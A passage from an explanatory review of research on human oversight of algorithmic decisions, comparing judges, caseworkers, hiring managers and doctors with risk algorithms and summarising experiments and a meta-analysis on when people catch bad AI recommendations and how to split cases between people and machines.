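At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants.

The lottery result is surprising because it suggests that the defendants who stayed in jail were less risky than those who went free. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. For both figures to be right, the misconduct rate among the detained defendants would have to be about 9%. That number is very uncertain, since an error of one point in the 14.7% would move it by about six points. Bail may be part of the explanation, because the researchers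 counted people who couldn't pay it as detained, and some of them were probably in jail because they were poor rather than dangerous.

The estimate depends heavily on extending those lines to 100%. If the researchers had not used the random assignment and had allowed for every possibility about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. But the main finding holds up under other reasonable methods. When they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the most favourable case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse. The result also changed little when they counted only missed court dates, counted only new arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

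### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The gap between judges was not just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half fairly well.

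Better and worse judges also treated the information the algorithm used in much the same way. They differed in how they handled *private information*, which is facts the judge has but the algorithm doesn't use. In this city, most of it came from a written report that included the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges, and any warning signs a court officer had noted. Judges generally decided before the hearing, a video call that usually lasted less than five minutes.

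To test whether this information helped, the researchers trained a model to predict judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The model copies a judge's habits but leaves out whatever else the judge was reacting to. The better judges outperformed their copy, so the extra information helped them. The worse judges did worse than their copy, which suggests that they were mostly adding noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar finding from an earlier study of bail judges by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model trained to imitate the judges would have reduced crime more than the judges did.

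The worse judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on the warning signs in the report. They also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk people in unrelated cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the better judges did. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

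Better judges were also more likely to order counselling or drug treatment instead of money bail, which may itself have kept people out of trouble. If so, part of these judges' advantage came from choosing better conditions for release, a task the algorithm was not designed to do, rather than from better prediction.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will be right for every court. Ideally, a court would let the best judges use their discretion and restrict the rest. But the researchers' estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, and a judge's override rate doesn't help identify them either.

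### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with results less favourable to the algorithm. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) calculates risk scores from age and criminal history, and a formula turns them into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. The published results cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled, and the researchers call them interim.

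The judge departed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation made the judge 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, but did not make the decisions detectably more accurate. The trial counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime without that requirement, or gave a signature bond to someone who was then arrested for one.

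The selective labels problem applies here too, since nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation helps because the two halves of the trial should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 20 fewer of them when the advice is visible, then about 20 more of them faced cash bail unnecessarily. The researchers can therefore measure how much the advice changed the number of errors without knowing how many there were in either half.

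The PSA never decided alone in the trial, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how it would have performed. It would clearly have demanded unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, but there was no clear difference in how often the two would have wrongly released people. Which one is better overall depends on how much harm each mistake does. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail does at least 1.78 times as much harm as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, neither was clearly better. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model now well behind the best, and it too was harsher than the judge.

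A large limitation of the trial is that it involved only one judge, who saw the scores only in even-numbered cases, as Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. A judge who wants to treat similar defendants alike may ignore a score that appears half the time, or start guessing what it would be in the other half. Either habit would make the scores look less influential than they might be if the judge saw them every time.

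### How both findings can hold

The two studies tested different things, although they seem to disagree about whether a court would do better to follow the algorithm. The mid-Atlantic study moved the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate, so it tested how well the algorithm ranks people by risk. The Dane County study tested the actual recommendations, which depended on a cutoff that local officials had already set. An algorithm that ranks people well can still recommend bail for far too many of them if the cutoff is in the wrong place.

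Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would commit a new crime if released. A tool ranks them perfectly by risk, but its strict cutoff means it recommends cash bail for the riskiest 40, including 15 who would not offend. A judge demands cash from only 20 people, of whom 12 would offend and eight would not. The judge imposes fewer unnecessary bails than the tool, eight against 15, as in Dane County. But if the tool also chose only 20 people, all of them would be people who would offend. At the same rate, the tool does much better than the judge, as in the mid-Atlantic city. The court's best option would be to keep the tool's ranking and relax its cutoff so that it recommends cash bail for fewer people.

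Skill may also explain part of the difference. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, the judge in Dane County may have been one of those who can. The tools were different too. The mid-Atlantic city built its algorithm from local cases and had updated it several times, and a tool that works well in one place may do worse in another.

The finding that advice did not help the Dane County judge could mean that the advice was poor, or that the judge followed the bad recommendations and rejected the good ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the advice helped the judge correctly choose which recommendations to reject.

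### Virginia and Kentucky

Other American courts adopted risk scores hoping to jail fewer people without increasing crime. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) looked at reforms in Virginia and Kentucky and argued that the scores' effects depend heavily on how judges use them.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the score, but with no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. The paper's 2019 version adds that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and that they seemed to use the scores less over time.

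The algorithm gave young defendants high risk scores because young people are more likely to reoffend, but judges in Virginia tended to be lenient with them. Many people think youth is a reason for mercy, so this leniency is better described as a disagreement about what a sentence is for than as an error. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that departures from the algorithm's advice also tended to produce longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests that some overrides came from bias.

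Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly, which was roughly the tradeoff the legislature wanted. The simulation assumes, however, that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so it does not solve the selective labels problem.

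A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges usually overruled this default. Releases rose slightly at first, but the effect faded within a few years as judges returned to their old habits.

Recommendations still affected judges' decisions in close cases. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. For defendants near the borderline, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendations changed how much blame judges could face, because if a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed official advice has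 a better defence than one who acted alone. On this account, a recommendation can change decisions even if the judge learns nothing new from it.

Across the courts, risk scores seem to have a small effect on average. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so even this benefit is uncertain.

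### Child-welfare screeners and hiring managers

Allegheny County's child welfare model provides some of the most encouraging evidence for human review. When someone phones the county to report possible abuse or neglect, a screener sees a risk score and decides whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault led the software to miscalculate some of the data behind the scores, making some scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

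Because the fault was an accident, it was a better test than asking people in a laboratory to look for errors they know are there. Screeners could form their own view of the risk from other information, including the caller's account and the family's records. Someone who saw only the score, or only the same data as the system, would find it much harder to spot a bad score. The study measured whether screeners noticed bad scores, so it does not establish that their overrides made children safer. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) cites more direct evidence from social services: a 2025 study by Grimon and Mills in which people and an algorithm achieved better outcomes together.

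By contrast, overrides were associated with worse results in the best-known field study of hiring, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018). The study covered 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more of these exceptions hired staff who left sooner.

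The researchers also found a way to partly avoid the selective labels problem. Managers sometimes passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, then hired the green one later. These green applicants stayed in the job longer than the yellow ones chosen ahead of them. This is fairly good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, at least if the firm wanted people to stay. A manager who valued speed or friendliness might have been right to make some of them.

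### Swedish caseworkers

Applicants in the hiring study were not randomly assigned to managers, so managers who made many exceptions may have worked in places where good staff were hard to find or keep. Rambjer avoids this problem in a study of Sweden's Public Employment Service, where jobseekers booked a time for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they would get.

The agency's algorithm predicted whether each person would find a job within six months without help. It then recommended either searching alone or joining a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score it was based on. The study covers 130,705 decisions made by 892 caseworkers in 2022. About 13% of those decisions differed from the recommendation.

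Rambjer adapted the method that Angelova and colleagues had used for bail decisions. If programme places are meant for those who need them most, the people left to search for work alone should be those most likely to find it. With the same share of people searching alone, those chosen by caseworkers had an employment rate 1.3 percentage points lower than those the algorithm would have chosen. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm, even though it classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The agency revised it in 2023 because of its poor performance.

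But the people who most need a programme may not gain the most from it. Someone with very poor prospects may remain unemployed after a short coaching course that might get a better-qualified person hired. A caseworker could sensibly give the place to the second person, and Rambjer's first measure would count that against the caseworker. Rambjer therefore also compared total employment. Caseworkers who overrode the algorithm more often had lower employment among all their jobseekers, so their overrides do not seem to have made better use of the programmes.

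Bad prediction probably explains only part of the problem. When caseworkers noted that they had rejected a programme because the jobseeker had good prospects of finding work, their choices were better than random. Rambjer suspects that caseworkers also had other aims. For example, the algorithm recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers moved some places to people born in Sweden. This made the allocation more even, but employment among the Swedish-born fell and employment among immigrants did not change.

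The Swedish records are less clear than the court records. They have no single entry for the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer had to infer it, often from whether the person started a programme within three months. Some apparent overrides may have been cases where the person started late or never turned up. Rambjer could also follow people for at most a year, which may be too short to see the benefit of a long training course.

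### What differs between the settings

Officials can improve on an algorithm only if they know something relevant that it doesn't. Allegheny screeners could hear an allegation and check it against a family's history. The better bail judges could learn from a report that a defendant was mentally ill or could not afford bail. But extra information can also mislead officials, as an out-of-state address misled some judges. It would help to tell officials which facts the algorithm already includes and which other facts have proved useful. Angelova and colleagues suggest, for instance, teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when they set bail.

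Officials often have a stronger incentive to avoid one kind of mistake than another. A judge may see a case in the news if someone they released commits a violent crime, but will probably never find out if they jailed a harmless person. In the mid-Atlantic city, court officers could also recommend departing from the algorithm, and did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of jail. The judges, however, overrode recommendations of jail much more readily than recommendations of release, so fear of blame cannot fully explain their decisions.

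Workload affects whether officials look for errors. Polish clerks had little time to question a profile. The mid-Atlantic judges could read a report, but in hearings of under five minutes they usually asked the defendant nothing. Longer hearings might have given them better information, or only more impressions that could mislead them. None of these studies varied the time available, so they cannot show which.

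Finally, an override can take more or less effort, and can carry more or less risk for the person who makes it.

| Setting | Override rate | What an override involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dane County judge | About 30% | The judge made the final decision |
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | 18% | A judge could depart from the advice for any reason |
| Swedish caseworkers | 13% | Some departures needed a recorded reason, others a committee's approval |
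| Polish job centre staff | 0.6% | The system recorded it, and a supervisor might object |

Overrides were rarest where they took the most effort, but the four settings used different tools and involved different kinds of decision, so the comparison does not prove that effort was the cause. Extra effort might be useful if it discouraged careless overrides more than careful ones. The extra effort stopped the Polish clerks from correcting profiles they knew were wrong, but the Allegheny screeners still rejected faulty scores when they needed a supervisor's approval.

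Requiring officials to give reasons also makes it easier to find where they predict well. Swedish caseworkers recorded reasons for 3,161 of their departures from the algorithm, mostly in their own words, and Rambjer used these to identify a group of well-predicted decisions that an agency could not have found from the override rate alone.

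## Experiments on whether reviewers notice bad recommendations

In an experiment, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, often because they planted the errors, so they can measure directly how many bad ones people catch. Researchers who study courts and job centres instead have to estimate what would have happened if an official had decided differently. However, the experimental tasks are usually artificial.

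### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

EU law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's research service ran an experiment to test whether it does (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train systems that predicted who would do well at the sums and who would repay generously. The "generic" systems used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones left out gender and nationality.

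Next, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants. From each pair, personnel staff chose one applicant to hire to do the sums, and bankers chose one to lend to. The researchers gave 474 participants advice from a fair system, 477 advice from a generic one, and 460 no advice. The advice graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. Participants who received advice knew which kind of system it came from, and the researchers warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

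Each participant's pay depended on one of their choices. Personnel staff earned four points for every sum their recruit got right, and bankers kept whatever their borrower repaid. On average, personnel staff received €6.00 and bankers received €4.40.

Participants followed the two systems equally often, but not very often. Even when the overall grades were as far apart as they could be, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They lost money as a result. The researchers' full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), found that bankers with the generic system got back 110 points per loan, but would have got 120 by always following it. Personnel staff hired people who did 60 sums instead of 65. These losses may be overstated, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test the systems on.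 But professionals without advice chose no better than at random, so they had little skill of their own to rely on instead.

Participants nevertheless chose Italians less often with the generic system than without advice. The change was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. Even a small change can add up over many decisions. Suppose a system always prefers the German in a pair with one German and one Italian, and this raises the share of Germans chosen from 50% to 55%. Over 10,000 pairs, Germans would get 1,000 more jobs than Italians, even though most people would seem to be mostly ignoring the system's advice.

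The results on gender are less clear. Without advice, participants leaned towards women, while the generic systems strongly favoured men. According to the 2024 paper, participants advised by the generic systems discriminated against women. The effect is weaker in the full report, where the generic systems mostly cancelled out the lean towards women and only male participants ended up favouring men. Participants advised by the fair systems did not lean towards women.

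People who received advice from the fair systems were still influenced by their own preferences. Before the task, participants had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to favour their own nationality. These preferences predicted their choices about equally well in all three groups, and German participants still favoured Germans when the fair system gave nationality no weight. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair advice partly to follow their own preferences. They had also worried that people might use neutral advice as a baseline for discriminating more precisely, but found no sign of this.

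Participants had little basis for overriding the system well because, unlike the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, they saw only the six characteristics that the system could already use or, in the fair version, deliberately ignored. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they saw their value in judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, which the experiment gave them no chance to do. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

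### Résumés with nothing to choose between them

People followed biased advice far more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a résumé-screening experiment with 528 participants. They had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good work histories, and one lacked the qualifications. With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group up to 90% of the time.

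Participants had more reason to disagree with the AI in the Commission's experiment than in Wilson and colleagues'. Wilson and colleagues matched the four qualified candidates, so participants could follow the AI without choosing someone less suited to the job. The Commission's applicants differed in education, income and age, and most participants had views about those differences. The Commission also told participants that the generic system might discriminate, while the résumé screeners had to infer the bias from a handful of recommendations. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson said that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious.

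A reviewer who sees one file at a time would find such a bias even harder to spot, because each recommendation to interview a well-qualified white candidate is reasonable on its own. Anyone who compared selection rates by race over a few hundred files would easily see the discrimination.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

Doctors often fail to notice bad recommendations even when they can check them against the evidence itself, as when reading a scan or listening to a heart. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and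 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a system that has worked well begins to fail. The 48 participants were described as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right nine times in the first ten recordings, six in the second ten, five in the third and never in the last. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

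Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the bad recommendations there. In the first block, doctors using the system did worse than the system would have done alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the system but worse than people working without it. Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers stayed steady throughout, so the recordings had not become harder.

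Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that they had noticed the system getting worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

A rough calculation shows how noticeable the bad recommendations were. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the system's. The doctor will disagree with the system on about 2.6 of the first ten recordings, 4.4 of the second ten, five of the third and eight of the last. The doctor could easily attribute the increase over the first three blocks to a run of difficult recordings, but eight disagreements in ten are hard to explain that way.

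But the doctors had good reason to doubt themselves. If a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with a system that is right 96% of the time, the odds are six to one that the system is right. Deferring made sense given the figure the researchers had told them, and their mistake was to keep believing it. Those who answered first lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the system, although their answers were as good as before.

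A real product would not usually fail as quickly as this system did, or end up always wrong. A slow decline in accuracy from 96% to 85% would do less damage per patient but be much harder for one doctor to detect.

Doctors can also ignore correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half from patients with a severely narrowed valve. The AI flagged every severe case. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases when working alone, and only slightly fewer with the AI's help. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease with less obvious measurements, and these errors persisted when they had the AI's help.

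### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to see whether people and AI generally do better together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The experiments used different tasks and scores, so the researchers converted every result to a common measure called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a slight correction for small samples. A *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below what it was compared with.

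The main comparison was with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. This standard is demanding, but it suits an organisation that is free to use either. Where the law requires a person to decide, the comparison with people alone is more relevant.

| Combination compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The better of the two, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
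| People alone, all experiments | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice helped people on average, but they still did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. People and AI together did better than either alone only where people were better than the AI to begin with. Combining them also worked better for creating something, such as text or an image, than for choosing between fixed options, which is nearly always what oversight involves. However, the gain on creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

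One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Per 100 bird pictures, the AI made 27 mistakes and the two together made only ten, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

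Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out the arithmetic behind such results. To beat the AI alone, people using it must correct more errors than they introduce, which is the break-even condition derived earlier with both kinds of mistake weighted equally. To also beat people working alone, they must abandon more wrong answers than right ones because of the AI's advice. People biased towards the AI can still meet both conditions if they and the AI tend to make different mistakes. But in seven clinical case studies, the researchers also found a "dominance trap", in which clinicians corrected the AI less when it was much more accurate than they were.

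The average covers experiments with very different results. Most of the AI systems tested are old, so AI probably now does better alone on more tasks.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Across the 106 experiments, explaining the AI's recommendations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together, although an explanation might help a reviewer see where the system has gone wrong. The grades for each characteristic in the Commission's experiment were also a form of explanation.

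Explanations can make people more likely to follow an AI's advice without making them better at catching its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations for advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference small enough to be chance. At the rates with explanations, if overriding correct advice is as bad as following wrong advice, people would improve on the AI's decisions only if it was wrong in more than 40% of cases.

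*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations stop people from accepting wrong answers only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the answer. Suppose a system refuses a benefit claim because the claimant earns too much. A note that income was "highly important" gives the reviewer nothing to check. If the note identifies the payslip and the figure taken from it, the reviewer can quickly see whether the system mistook a yearly salary for a monthly one.

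*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12% in a question-answering task. But a wrong explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which misleading text and misleading pictures reinforced each other, while people were more likely to question the AI when the text and pictures conflicted.

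A simpler idea is to show reviewers how confident the system is, so they can concentrate on the doubtful cases. This works only if the system is well *calibrated*, meaning it is right in about 90% of the cases where its stated confidence is 90%. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that many modern systems are not well calibrated, though it also cites a medical study in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when they saw the AI's confidence. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, showing confidence made no significant difference overall.

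A confidence display is least reliable when a system has begun to fail, which is the situation the heart-sound trial simulated. The fault that corrupts the system's answers can also corrupt its confidence scores, so it may keep reporting high confidence. The 96% accuracy figure was similarly misleading, because it dated from before the malfunction and participants had no way to update it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

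Someone who sees an AI's recommendation first may look only for evidence that supports it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that *cognitive forcing*, a set of methods for making people think for themselves, reduced overreliance on AI. One common method requires people to commit to an answer before the system shows its own.

The heart-sound trial tested this version and found no overall benefit. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the advice were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% of the time for those who saw the advice first. The difference is little more than one recording in ten, in groups of 24 people, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. The trial gives stronger evidence that answering first doesn't reliably stop people from following bad advice, because participants who had written down the right answer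 still changed it when the system disagreed.

One reason may be that answering first makes every disagreement explicit. If people trust the system more than themselves, each disagreement further lowers their confidence in themselves. The method might work better where reviewers have good reason to trust their own judgment, or where a third person settles disagreements.

Having reviewers answer before they see the advice produces useful data, even if it doesn't improve their decisions. The researchers could tell that the faulty advice had lowered accuracy only because they had unaided answers from half the participants. An organisation that recorded its reviewers' first answers on some cases could make the same comparison once it knew the correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first might also help preserve diagnostic skills. However, it requires reviewers to do the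 whole job before looking at the advice, which removes much of the time saving the system was meant to provide.

### Training with known errors

Managers could also show reviewers examples of the system's mistakes, or tell them afterwards which planted errors they missed. Like the paper on AI-written software described earlier, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting errors and having people do some of the work unaided. It also proposes enforced breaks, but does not report a trial of any of these ideas.

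Planted errors might counter the low-prevalence effect by making errors less rare, but reviewers who expect more errors will probably also raise more false alarms. A trial would need to count both the false alarms and the errors caught, and check whether people trained on one kind of error also catch other kinds.

Wilson and colleagues tested a different sort of training. Some of their participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a group with an idea, before they screened résumés. The test resembles exercises in employers' unconscious bias training. Taking the test increased the selection of candidates whose race did not match the stereotype for the job by 13%. This is encouraging, but participants took the test immediately before the task, so the result doesn't show whether the effect would last.

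### Outcome feedback

Reviewers who are never told whether they were right cannot easily learn when to trust the system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only ten. The typical experiment had 30 cases in one session and no practice.

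The average *g* was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in experiments that also gave explanations, where the average was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. People may need feedback to learn which explanations suggest a bad recommendation. Without it, reading many plausible explanations may only make them more trusting.

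The evidence is still thin, since only 24 of the 370 results came from experiments with both feedback and explanations, and the margin of error around their average includes zero. No experiment varied feedback alone, so the ones that gave it may have had better results for other reasons. In The Parliament Magazine, a researcher in the field describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

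Feedback also depends on someone knowing the correct answer. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within weeks, but employers and bail judges see outcomes only for the people they hire or release, which is known as the selective labels problem. Feedback from those cases alone could even mislead a judge, who would hear about wrong releases but not wrong detentions.

### From paid tasks to professional work

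All 370 results in the meta-analysis came from laboratory or online settings, and none of the participants had to do several tasks at once. The type of participant made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring about the use of online volunteers. But even when participants are professionals, an artificial task differs from their job. The Commission recruited personnel staff and asked them to guess how many sums a stranger could do. If they had always followed the generic system, they would have earned about 84 cents more. Those who discussed the experiment afterwards saw a resemblance to their work but criticised the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the advice.

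Experiments may overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch, because errors are so common in them. Dratsch and colleagues' system was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the heart-sound system was wrong in half of its 40 cases. Reviewers at work usually see far fewer errors and will probably catch a smaller share of them. Participants also know that researchers are studying them, which may make them more careful.

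Other features of experiments make people look worse than they are. Experiments can leave out options that professionals often have, such as ordering another test, phoning the applicant or asking a colleague. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that in some experiments even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right answer, so participants' failures reveal little about human judgment. The Commission's experiment is open to this objection, since a person's age and income don't show how fast they can add.

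The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of what happens in a hospital or a personnel department. The general finding that people often do no better when they depart from a system's advice is more reliable, because the field studies of caseworkers and hiring managers had similar results.

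## Dividing cases between people and machines

In the pooled experiments, people and AI working on the same case did worse on average than the better of the two alone. An organisation can instead use a *hybrid model*, which divides the cases or the steps between them. This also saves time, because people no longer have to review everything.

In the simplest design, the machine settles the clear cases and passes the rest to a person. An insurer's software might pay a claim that is almost certainly valid and send a doubtful one to a claims handler.

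In another design, a person and a machine decide every case separately, and a second person settles their disagreements. This works only if the two make different mistakes, because nobody looks again at a case that both got wrong in the same way. It also saves less work, since a person still has to read every case once.

A machine can also rank cases, so people start with the most suspicious and work down the list until they run out of time. A tax office might use this method to choose which returns to inspect. The returns at the bottom go through unread, although nobody has decided they are correct.

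Finally, an organisation can let the machine approve cases but never refuse them. Cigna says its claims system works this way. No one is then refused by a machine alone, but wrong approvals go through without a person seeing them. Reviewers also receive cases that the machine has already marked for refusal, and may simply sign them. It also isn't always obvious which outcome is the adverse one. In cancer screening, an all-clear is the welcome result, but a wrong all-clear is more dangerous than an unnecessary second test.

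In all these designs except separate reading, the machine decides some cases that no person has looked at. The legal limits on solely automated decisions may apply to those cases.

### When to pass a case on

A deferral rule compares the expected losses from letting the machine or a person decide. Let *M* be the expected loss if the machine decides, which is its chance of being wrong multiplied by the harm a wrong decision does. Let *P* be the expected loss if a person decides, and *c* the cost of the person's time. The machine should pass the case on if

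*M* > *P* + *c*

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a paper on routing cases to experts, treats consulting an expert as worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. This is the earlier break-even condition for review, with wages included and applied to each kind of case separately.

If review costs nothing and all mistakes are equally bad, each case should go to whoever is most likely to be right, whether person or machine. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves this for any number of experts. A machine's low confidence is therefore not enough reason to call in a person. If the machine has a 60% chance of being right about a case and a person has a 55% chance, the machine should decide it.

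Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims. A wrong decision does £500 of harm on average, and a review costs £5. The agency sorts the claims into three bands by the machine's confidence. It knows from past claims how often the machine and the agency's staff are wrong in each band.

| Machine's confidence | Claims | Machine wrong | Person wrong | *M* | *P* + *c* | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
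| High | 7,000 | 1% | 3% | £5 | £20 | Machine |
| Middle | 2,000 | 10% | 8% | £50 | £45 | Person |
| Low | 1,000 | 35% | 15% | £175 | £80 | Person |

The machine alone would get 620 claims wrong, and people alone would get 520 wrong. Splitting the claims between them reduces the errors to 380, and staff review 3,000 claims instead of 10,000. Accuracy improves because the machine is better at one group of claims and people are better at the others. If one of them were better at every group, a split could still save money but would not improve accuracy.

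In the middle band, people are more accurate than the machine by only two percentage points, so each £5 review prevents £10 of harm on average. If a wrong decision did less than £250 of harm, the machine should decide those claims, even though people would make fewer mistakes.

### When reviewers are scarce

Now suppose that staff can review only 1,500 claims. Before counting wages, a review prevents £100 of harm in the low-confidence band and £10 in the middle band. Staff should therefore review all 1,000 low-confidence claims and 500 from the middle band. If they can review only 800, they should review only low-confidence claims, and the machine has to decide the other 200 in that band.

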